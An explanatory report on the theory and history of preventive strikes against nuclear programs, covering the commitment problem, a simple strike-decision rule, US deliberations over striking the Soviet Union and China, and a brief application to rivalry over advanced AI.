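# Preventive strikes on rival nuclear programs and what they imply for AI programs

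## What is a preventive strike, and why would a state launch one?

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability, launched when the rival is not about to attack. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, and strikes on nuclear programs have mostly targeted reactors, uranium plants and the factories that supply them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Only a handful happened outside an ongoing war. He also describes many attacks that governments planned or discussed but never carried out.

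### Prevention, pre-emption and strikes that never happened

A preventive strike differs from a pre-emptive one, which a state launches because it believes its rival is about to attack. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. A state that pre-empts wants to strike first rather than second, while one that attacks preventively would rather fight sooner than later, usually because the military balance is moving in its rival's favour. The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which RAND considers arguably the only unambiguous pre-emptive war in a century. Preventive attacks are more common, though still infrequent.

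International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, which makes prevention more politically damaging. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer the word "pre-emption". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used it for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, and the US and British governments used it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which RAND classes as preventive. Some cases have features of both. When Israel was considering an attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the threat lay in the future, but the chance to remove it was about to disappear.

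A limited preventive strike, in which the attacker destroys one or more sites and then stops, also differs from a preventive war, in which it attacks the rival's armed forces and perhaps its government. *Putin's Preventive War*, a 2025 article on the invasion of Ukraine, gives China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as examples of preventive war. A target that responds with force can turn a limited strike into an all-out war, as Levy points out in *Preventive War*, and the attacker presumably takes this into account beforehand.

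A considered strike is an attack that senior officials seriously examined or planned but did not carry out. India's plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta are an example. According to Fuhrmann, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy the plant in 1982 and again in 1984, in a joint operation with Israel. She approved plans for a raid, but India called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks war with Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead. Cases like this one matter because a study limited to strikes that were carried out would leave out the times when leaders considered attacking and decided against it.

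Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive, the wish to fight now because one expects to be weaker or more exposed later. He knows of no war that this motive alone was enough to cause.

### The commitment problem

A declining state's fear of a rising one is not enough to explain why a rational government would attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, some settlement should exist that gives each of them about what it would win by fighting and spares both the damage. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so an explanation of preventive war also has to show what stops it from offering concessions that would satisfy its rival.

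Fearon argues that the rising state would have to keep making concessions after it becomes the stronger party, and no court or police force can make it do so. This is called the commitment problem: because a rising state cannot commit to not using its future power, a bargain that suits both sides today may not hold.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. In a simplified version of his model with invented numbers, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year onwards. War destroys a tenth of everything, and the winner keeps the rest.

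1. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year, and the rising state 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
2. These add up to 0.90, so peace leaves 0.10 to share. A permanent division of 0.68 and 0.32 would be better for both than a war today.
3. Next year, however, the rising state could get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 by fighting, and it will no longer accept less. That leaves 0.37 for the declining state.
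4. The declining state can work this out in advance. Even if its rival handed over everything in the first year, one good year would not make up for a long run of 0.37 instead of 0.63. So it attacks now.

In general, a declining state that cares enough about the future prefers to fight when Δ × (1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is above 0.1. If the rival's chance had risen only from 0.30 to 0.35, the left side would have been 0.045, and the declining state would have done better to wait (it would keep 0.685 a year). Roughly, a state is tempted to use force when it expects the shift in power to exceed the losses from fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emption: a state that holds its fire lets its rival gain the advantage of striking first, which is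 also a sudden shift in power.

In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more. It does not have to fear a later attack, and the argument holds even if the two states understand each other perfectly and neither wants conquest. Leaders do not always give this reason. After the 1981 raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, spoke of Iraqi bombs that would have destroyed his country, not of lost bargaining power. A bomb in a hostile neighbour's hands gives grounds for both fears, and both can influence the same decision.

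The argument also does not show that war must follow. Fearon applies it to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been unenforceable and so not worth making. Still, he concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself.

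In principle, a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. The Agreed Framework of 1994, which settled a crisis between the United States and North Korea over North Korea's nuclear program, looks like a bargain of this type. The United States had strongly considered using force beforehand. Fuhrmann calls the settlement temporary, as one would expect when nobody can enforce the terms.

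So far the rise in power has been something that just happens, as when one economy outgrows another. A nuclear program is a choice, and Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this changes the analysis. If a rival can see every step of a weapons program, it can threaten to strike as soon as the work begins. The threat makes the investment pointless, and the result is peace. But when the work can be hidden, a government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its adversaries know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence of a weapons program. On this account, uncertainty about the program leads to the attack, and a state that isn't building a weapon can become a target if it cannot prove that it isn't.

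### A simple rule for striking

According to Levy, the decision to strike a rival close to a military threshold depends on how likely and how damaging a response would be, whether the attack would degrade the program, and how soon the target could rebuild. Adding the uncertainty that Debs and Monteiro stress gives a simple rule. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are made up.

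Strike if b × (q0 − q1) × L > C

Here b is the probability the attacker assigns to the weapons program being real. The chance that the program succeeds is q0 without a strike and q1 after one. The attacker loses L if the program succeeds, and C by striking.

Let b = 0.8, q0 = 0.6, q1 = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 15. The left side is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24, which is more than 15, so the attacker should strike. Now suppose the bombing makes the target's leaders more determined, and they put more money and better people into reconstitution (the rebuilding of the program, at the old site or elsewhere). If this raises q1 to 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the left side falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8, and the attacker should hold back. The decision changes at a q1 of about 0.41, and an intelligence service probably could not tell 0.35 from 0.45 in advance. If the reaction pushed q1 above q0, the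 strike would be a mistake even if C were zero.

The period over which one measures q0 and q1 also matters. A raid that delays a bomb by three years looks excellent to a government that plans three years ahead, but much less so to one that plans twenty years ahead. Levy similarly says that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefits may be too temporary to justify the risk.

In the first example, the strike is worthwhile if b is above 0.5. If C were 5 instead of 15, b would only need to be above roughly 0.17. A state that would lose little by striking therefore has reason to strike on weak evidence, which fits Debs and Monteiro's argument. If the program turns out not to exist, the attacker has incurred C without any benefit and may have given the target a reason to start one.

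C includes the raid itself, the diplomatic damage and the risk of war. The 15 above could be 5 for the raid and the diplomatic damage, plus 10 for a 10% chance of a war that costs 100. If the chance of war rises to 25%, C becomes 30, which exceeds the strike's value of 24. Fuhrmann reports that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military costs would be too high.

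L depends on who is building the bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although the two states were far from friendly. Fuhrmann explains this partly by the absence of a major war between them, and statistical work on past attacks also points to violent rivalry as a factor. L can also include the expense of living with an armed rival. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

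The rule leaves out at least two things. First, a state that can find allies or build up its own forces has less need to strike, even when the inequality favors striking. Second, L and C may fall on different people. An elected leader bears the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the harm from delay to a successor. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought politicians unlikely to take an enormous gamble for a speculative gain in the distant future. But Levy also cites psychological research showing that people tend to accept more risk when every option looks like a loss, which may well be how the leaders of a declining state see their options. It is difficult to predict which tendency will prevail in a given cabinet.

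### Two routes to a bomb

A bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and states have obtained it in two ways.

The plutonium route requires a reactor, where some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. The uranium route requires enrichment instead of a reactor. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, and enrichment raises that share. Enrichment plants now mostly use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that work together in large numbers. Uranium with 20% or more U-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapons usually use about 90%.

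Argentina worked on both technologies. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) write that it began reclaiming plutonium from spent fuel on a pilot scale in 1968 and later built a secret enrichment plant, which became known in 1983. American officials suspected a weapons program. Monteiro and Debs think that Argentina was not seeking a bomb, and they note that enrichment to 20% was consistent with its plans for nuclear-powered submarines. In the notation above, b may be well below 1 even when a rival can see the machinery clearly.

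The routes differ in how easily an enemy can find and destroy the equipment. A reactor is a large building that takes years to construct and cannot be moved. Centrifuges fit into ordinary-looking halls or underground, and a state that has learned to make them can install more somewhere else. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint facility when Israel attacked them, meaning a site whose loss halts the whole program because no other site can do its work. Well before Iran's nuclear sites were bombed, he named six known facilities there that an attacker would probably have to destroy, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Qom. An attacker may also not know about every site. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped American bombing because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

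All else equal, a strike on a reactor should therefore lower q1 more than a strike on centrifuges would, at least if the target does not switch to the other route.

### The question about AI, and the cases

People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence because a lead in AI might produce the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell describes. A government might expect a rival to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or far more capable systems. It could then fear a permanent loss of bargaining power, and it could not enforce any promise by the rival to use the advantage gently. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument in this way and sees a significant risk of war before any state has developed superintelligence. The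 essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but this report would call it preventive. Some strategists already propose deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The argument about motives carries over to AI fairly easily, but it is less clear whether an AI program has a single site, like a reactor, whose loss would stop the work.

The table lists the main nuclear cases. All but the last come from Fuhrmann's survey, and "in wartime" marks attacks during a war that had already begun.

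| Date | Attacker | Target | Struck or only considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | German-controlled heavy-water plant in Norway | Struck, in wartime |
| Early Cold War | United States | Soviet Union | Considered |
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Considered |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel (Dimona) | Considered |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, by then nuclear-armed | Considered |
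| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa (Y Plant) | Considered |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq (Osirak) | Struck, in wartime |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq (Osirak) | Struck |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan (Kahuta) | Considered |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Iran (Bushehr) | Struck, in wartime |
| 1991 | United States | Iraq (several sites) | Struck, in wartime |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Considered |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria (al Kibar) | Struck |
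| From 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran (several sites) | Struck |

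## Why did the United States not strike the Soviet Union while it was ahead?

From 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it stayed far ahead for several years afterward. Its officials knew the lead would shrink, and many thought war with the Soviet Union was likely. If the preventive motive is ever enough to start a war, it should have been enough here. Generals, scholars and a secretary of defense argued for an attack, and President Dwight Eisenhower raised the possibility, but neither he nor his predecessor, Harry Truman, ordered one.

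Nearly everyone assumed that bombing the Soviet Union would start a third world war, so the question was whether to fight that war early. People who considered an attack rarely had in mind a raid on just a few nuclear sites.

### The years of monopoly, 1945–1949

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project that built the bomb, argued in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would let no foreign power have atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country began to make them, such an America would destroy its capacity to do so before that country became dangerous (quoted in Silverstone 2003, *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*).

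The Joint Intelligence Committee, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), had already gone further. Within months of the war's end, it recommended an atomic attack if scientific and industrial progress brought the Soviet Union close to being able to attack the United States or defend itself against an American attack. Under the second condition, good air defenses alone would have been grounds for war.

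Similar ideas reached the White House through a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the board concluded that only offensive measures would be generally effective as a defense, and that the country must be prepared to use them before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that they pointed towards a new legal definition of aggression. The president would have a duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Gentile treats all this as planning for preventive war, though some of it is closer to pre-emption, because the board was worried about an enemy preparing a surprise attack. Still, the bracketed paragraphs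 show that senior officers wanted the president to consider striking first while the United States had its atomic monopoly.

Preventive action had support outside the government. Silverstone describes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, as a strong proponent who expected a war between the great powers anyway and thought it would do far less harm before the Soviet Union had bombs. Scholars still argue over whether Russell wanted a war or only the threat of one. He usually proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept international control of atomic energy or face war. In the 1950s he denied that he had ever supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it and explained that he had thought war might become necessary if the Russians kept refusing.

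An ultimatum differs from an attack because it leaves the rival a way out. International inspectors might also have eased the commitment problem by checking a promise that nobody would otherwise have believed. But an ultimatum differs less from an attack if one expects Stalin to refuse, and a threat of war is only useful if one is prepared to carry it out.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the bomb, seems to have had fewer reservations. His 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine quoted him as asking why people who were willing to bomb the Russians tomorrow should not do it today. The obituary did not say when he made the remark, so it is poor evidence of what he advised during the American monopoly.

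Advocates also made a moral case. The political writer James Burnham argued that if war was coming anyway, there was a duty to fight it early, when it would be less bloody. Some compared Stalin with Hitler. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's files, Russell and Winston Churchill reasoned that the Soviet Union deserved the preventive war that Germany should have faced in the 1930s.

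Burnham's argument depends on the war being unavoidable, and it never came. The passage from the book *Ethical Realism* in VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006) treats the preventive-war school as refuted by history, since the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked and eventually collapsed by itself. This reasoning is a little too simple, because a war that did not happen may still have been fairly likely, and nobody in 1948 could know how the next forty years would go. But a fair chance of a later war was not enough to justify starting one immediately, and the advocates of preventive war had no good way to estimate that chance.

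Truman did not answer them publicly in these years. According to Silverstone, he believed that the United States could stay decisively superior for a long time, even in an arms race. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought probable. A government that expected its monopoly to last into the 1950s had little reason to think in 1948 that its chance to strike was about to pass. By the time American leaders felt the urgency that theories of preventive war assume, the Soviet Union already had a bomb.

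### What an atomic offensive could have achieved

The American monopoly was also much weaker than it sounds. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the country had no bombs ready for immediate use. The table gives approximate stockpiles. The American figures for 1949 and 1954 come from counts the US government released much later.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
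|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | None |
| 1948 | 50 | None |
| 1949 | 170 | Material for two by the end of the year, besides the one tested |
| 1950 | Nearly 300 | 10–20 (American estimate at the time) |
| 1954 | 1,700 | 200 (American forecast made in 1950) |

During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Forrestal and the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, recommended that Truman consider using a war plan called Broiler. The planners hoped to destroy half of Soviet industry with about 100 atomic bombs and expected seven million Soviet casualties. According to Silverstone, the United States had 50 bombs and 32 B-29 bombers that could deliver them. Even with enough bombs, each aircraft would have had to fly about three missions and return from at least the first two.

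The Joint Chiefs then set up a committee to examine what an atomic offensive would do. The Harmon Report, which the committee produced in May 1949, estimated that attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country. Gentile adds that the committee did not expect the bombing to break the population's will, and thought it might even unite people behind the government and make them more willing to fight. The committee saw speed as the main advantage of an atomic offensive, because nothing else could seriously damage the Soviet war economy so quickly.

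Meanwhile the Soviet army would have been moving west. The Joint Chiefs approved a new emergency plan, Offtackle, in December 1949. According to Holloway, its planners assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet offensives and that the Western allies were too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa, continue bombing, and later fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944–45. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war.

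These plans assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. An American surprise attack might have destroyed more aircraft and supplies on the ground, so the estimates are probably too pessimistic for a preventive war. But even with surprise, the Soviet divisions would still have been in Central Europe, and Truman would still have had too few bombs.

Under the simple rule for striking, the losses from such an offensive seem to outweigh the gains. In 1948 or 1949 it would have delayed the Soviet bomb, perhaps by years. To prevent the bomb permanently, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or keep bombing it. It would also have lost Western Europe, which American policy was largely meant to protect. Groves's argument left out these consequences because he wrote as if a government could destroy a nuclear program and then stop.

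### Refusal in 1950

After the Soviet test, Truman asked for a review of American strategy. A team led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote it between February and April 1950. The review, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, is best known for its call for rapid rearmament, but it also contains the clearest official discussion of preventive war from this period.

Nitze's team believed that the Kremlin wanted to dominate the world and that the American military position was getting worse. They thought the Soviet Union might have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough for a surprise attack that could be decisive. They compared four options: continuing existing policy, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and building up Western strength much faster.

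NSC-68 first argued against war on military grounds. It held that the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but that this would not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still "dominate most or all of Eurasia". A long war would follow, and much of what the United States wanted to defend in Western Europe would be destroyed.

The National Security Council paper NSC 68 also argued that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It expected people abroad to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. Even victory, it argued, would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. The paper therefore ruled out any attack except a response to a blow already "on its way or about to be delivered", which meant rejecting preventive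 war but leaving room for pre-emption.

Nitze's team recommended the buildup instead, to push back the date when Soviet bombs would become a mortal danger and to give the Soviet system time to change. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, led the government to fund the buildup. Military spending requests rose from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*.

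The Korean War also brought the case for preventive war into the open. On 25 August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, told an audience in Boston that the United States should be willing to do anything for peace, even start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson also favored preventive war, but he argued for it only in private.

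Anderson's claim comes closest to the limited strikes that Israel later carried out. In *Background For War*, a survey of the options published soon after Anderson made it, Time (1950) pointed out that he could only have meant the factories. The bombs the Soviet Union had already made would be hidden elsewhere, and nobody outside knew how many there were (the magazine guessed more than 10 and fewer than 60). After such a strike, the magazine argued, the Soviet army would take Western Europe, which was worth more than all the Russian targets American bombers could destroy. Striking production facilities can stop a state from building its first bomb but does much less against one that already has some.

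Vandenberg removed Anderson from his post for advocating preventive war to a newspaper, which contradicted official policy. Vandenberg had asked Truman to consider Broiler two years before, so the idea itself probably did not shock him. Truman responded publicly that preventive wars were the "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". In his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing except peace.

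### Eisenhower reopens the question

Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and in August the Soviet Union tested an early type of hydrogen bomb. By then Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was recommending a major effort to relax tensions with Moscow. Dulles feared that the United States could not match what a dictatorship could extract from its people, and that trying would ruin the economy.

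Eisenhower replied in a September 1953 memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, that he agreed about the danger. If the contest went on indefinitely, he wrote, its cost would drive the country either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". Americans would then have to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best possible moment.

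In the memorandum, Eisenhower described what the country would have to consider if an expensive arms race never ended. He did not say that this point had come, and he gave no instruction to prepare an attack. Even so, he saw preventive war as a possible duty, whereas Truman had called it a dictator's weapon. Eisenhower worried about the permanent cost of deterrence at least as much as about a Soviet attack, and in Powell's model that cost can also be a reason for war.

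Eisenhower returned several times to the idea of striking the Soviet Union while the United States was ahead. When Churchill suggested to him that the West perhaps ought to act before the Soviet Union had as many bombs as America, Eisenhower answered that "it ought to be considered". At a National Security Council meeting in June 1954, he asked whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. According to the notes, he said he had raised this before and had never done so facetiously.

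In the spring of 1954, an advance study group of the Joint Chiefs presented Eisenhower with a study in which it suggested that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war" in the near future, before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace, according to the historian David Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983). General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles.

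Eisenhower ended the discussion fairly soon afterward. He told reporters in August that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed a preventive war. NSC 5440, a policy paper from the end of the year, committed the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The words about provoking war would also cover what the study group had suggested.

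Silverstone finds three reasons why Eisenhower decided against a preventive strike. By 1954 the United States could no longer prevent a Soviet nuclear response, which would probably kill millions of Americans. Eisenhower also asked what anyone would do with the world after winning such a war. And he thought it practically impossible for Congress to meet in secret, debate a surprise war and vote for it. Unlike Eisenhower, Dulles objected on moral grounds, arguing that no man should claim the power to decide that killing tens of millions would benefit mankind.

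### Three explanations

One explanation is that the United States lacked the means. This works well up to 1949, because with 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, an attack could not have done what its advocates promised. Silverstone himself concedes that America's moral limits were "never truly put to the test" in those years. But a lack of means explains Truman's intentions less well, because the shortage was partly his choice. He never ordered a crash program to acquire the forces that a preventive war would need.

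The shortage of bombs explains less and less of American restraint after 1949. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way flights. On paper this was probably the best opportunity of the decade, since the American arsenal had become large and the Soviet one was still tiny. But Western Europe was as exposed as before, and part of the American army was soon fighting in Korea. Any argument that the United States lacked the means to strike has to include these facts as well as the number of bombs.

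Silverstone looks at moral and democratic restraint. His best evidence is from 1950: Truman's statement, Anderson's removal and the language of Nitze's team. Opinion polls are also evidence of restraint. In July 1950, 15 percent of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79 percent did not. In August 1954, Gallup asked about going to war while the United States still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 13 percent agreed and 76 percent disagreed. That autumn, 64 percent expected a major war sooner or later, so most people apparently did not want to start a war even though they believed one was coming.

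Silverstone admits that the polls do not show why people opposed preventive war. They may have feared the war rather than thought it shameful. His reading of the 1950 strategy paper is also somewhat one-sided. He quotes a long passage from it but omits the military argument between the remark that preventive war is unacceptable to Americans and the remark that a surprise attack would be repugnant to them. He is right that moral and political considerations mattered, since Nitze's team wrote that they ruled out an attack. But the same officials had just explained that the attack would probably fail. They also expected the public to rally behind a war once it had begun, which suggests that public opinion was a weak barrier.

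Eisenhower's restraint is harder than Truman's to explain by a norm against preventive war. Silverstone finds no instinctive distaste for preventive war in Eisenhower, who could even describe it as a moral duty but still refused to wage one. Silverstone's 2003 paper therefore claims only that restraint was real but unevenly shared. The publisher's description of his later book, *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), goes further, crediting the norm with a "decisive restraining effect". One can argue this for Truman in 1950, but it does not fit the reasons Eisenhower gave for refusing.

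The historian Marc Trachtenberg's 1988–89 article "A 'Wasting Asset'" focuses more on how seriously people took the idea of an attack than on why it never came. The title refers to the view that a nuclear lead loses its value over time. Trachtenberg argued that worry about the shifting balance was a persistent part of American strategy between 1949 and 1954, and that people near the top seriously considered preventive war. Groves's statement, the exchange with Churchill and the notes from June 1954 all support him, and make it hard to dismiss preventive war as an idea that interested only a few Air Force generals.

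Evidence that leaders considered a war does not explain why they rejected it. Trachtenberg, as Silverstone reports his view, cites both practical obstacles and moral opposition, but does not make clear which would have been enough alone. Eisenhower's remark that something ought to be considered is also far from showing that he intended to do it, since presidents raise such questions partly to hear the objections.

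The expected losses from a war seem to have been the most consistent obstacle. Until about 1950 the main expected loss was Western Europe, and by 1954 the expected losses included American cities as well. No planner could ever promise Truman or Eisenhower a short war that would eliminate the Soviet program and keep the allies safe. Moral restraint may have mattered most earlier, when Truman chose not to prepare the forces needed for a strike. A crash program might have supplied the missing bombers and bombs in those years, but his government was negotiating at the United Nations for international control of atomic energy, including America's own arsenal.

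## Why did the United States plan against China's bomb and then accept it?

In the early 1960s China looked like a much easier target than the Soviet Union had been. It had no nuclear weapons, it could not reach American cities, and it had only a few large nuclear plants. The Soviet Union was still formally its ally but had stopped helping its nuclear program. President John F. Kennedy wanted to act against the plants, and American officials spent more than a year and a half looking for a way to destroy them. But in September 1964 his successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided to let China test a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a title taken from an official phrase for stopping China before its first test.

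### Kennedy's alarm

Mao Zedong authorized the nuclear program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He told the Communist Party's leaders in 1956 that China needed the bomb to avoid being bullied, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014).

American officials understood this motive fairly well, but it did not reassure Kennedy. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless the Chinese gave up. Twelve days later Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with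 the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb.

In private he could be more specific. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered him musing that an "anonymous airplane" might take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". Foster himself said at a White House meeting in June 1963 that Washington and Moscow together could handle the Chinese, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr notes that such an accident would have been hard to stage deep in the interior of China.

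Kennedy took this position before anyone in his government had thoroughly analyzed what a Chinese bomb would change. Some officials wanted to reduce the bomb's impact rather than stop China from building it. In 1961 the State Department's head of planning, George McGhee, proposed encouraging India, and perhaps even helping it, to test a device before China did, so that the first Asian state to do so would be non-communist. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because he did not see how the United States could reverse a policy of spreading nuclear weapons.

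### Asking Moscow for help

By 1963 China and the Soviet Union were quarreling bitterly, and Kennedy hoped to exploit the split. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, suggested that Washington and Moscow agree to keep both Germany and China from getting nuclear weapons, since the Soviets feared a nuclear-armed Germany about as much as the Americans feared a nuclear-armed China. The two governments could then compel China to stop, Harriman wrote, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

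Soviet approval would have lowered C, the cost of striking, because the worst danger in attacking China was a wider war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar point in April 1963, when the Pentagon asked them how to persuade or force China to sign a test ban. They listed propaganda, a blockade, sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. They thought that with Soviet cooperation, China might give in quickly to air strikes instead of escalating.

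Without it, they were surprisingly cautious. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum, called overt military force "unrealistic", partly because of the commitment problem: nobody could guarantee that China would keep to a test ban signed under duress.

Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Premier Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese program or accept American action. Given what Kennedy said elsewhere, "action" seems more likely to have meant a military option, though some historians doubt that it meant bombing. Harriman returned with a Limited Test Ban Treaty but no agreement on China. Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China would threaten his country and predicted that the bomb would make Beijing "more restrained", since states without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

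He may have believed this, but he would have found it hard to say anything else. A Chinese delegation had just broken off talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have discussed an attack on a fellow communist state without serious trouble at home. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had already rebuffed Bundy in May and complained about American plans to share control of nuclear missiles with West Germany and other allies. Kennedy was willing to consider trading those plans away, but Rusk was not.

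### Bombers and saboteurs

American officials then considered acting without the Soviets. On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack that would damage and delay the program as much as possible. They finished the plan in mid-December. It required so many sorties that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants, an idea that officials apparently ignored.

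In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, visited Washington. He offered men for commando raids on China's nuclear sites and asked for transport and technical help. Bundy was interested. Kennedy asked whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men to places as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. Chiang answered that the CIA thought it feasible. Kennedy had heard similar assurances before the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, and he told Chiang that he did not want another operation based more on hope than on realistic appraisal. McCone and Chiang still agreed to set up a joint group to study raids.

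The planning went beyond talk. That autumn the Americans had a Nationalist pilot try to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou, but the flight failed. They wanted to learn whether the suspected reactor there was running, because they would have ruled out attacking a running reactor. On 18 November, four days before Kennedy's assassination, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Maxwell Taylor, circulated a paper on preventing or delaying the Chinese bomb, under the heading "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO".

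### Robert Johnson's argument

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, asked whether a Chinese bomb mattered enough to justify the methods the Pentagon and the CIA were working on to stop it. He finished a draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and circulated a shorter version in October.

Johnson based his argument on the asymmetry between American nuclear forces, which could devastate China, and Chinese forces, which would not be able to hit the United States for a long time. A few Chinese bombs would also be vulnerable, so if China threatened its neighbors with them, it would risk losing them, and much else, to an American attack. Johnson therefore thought China would use nuclear weapons first only if its mainland was under serious attack. He expected Chinese leaders to want the bomb as a deterrent and to stay as careful as they had been. The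 Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry".

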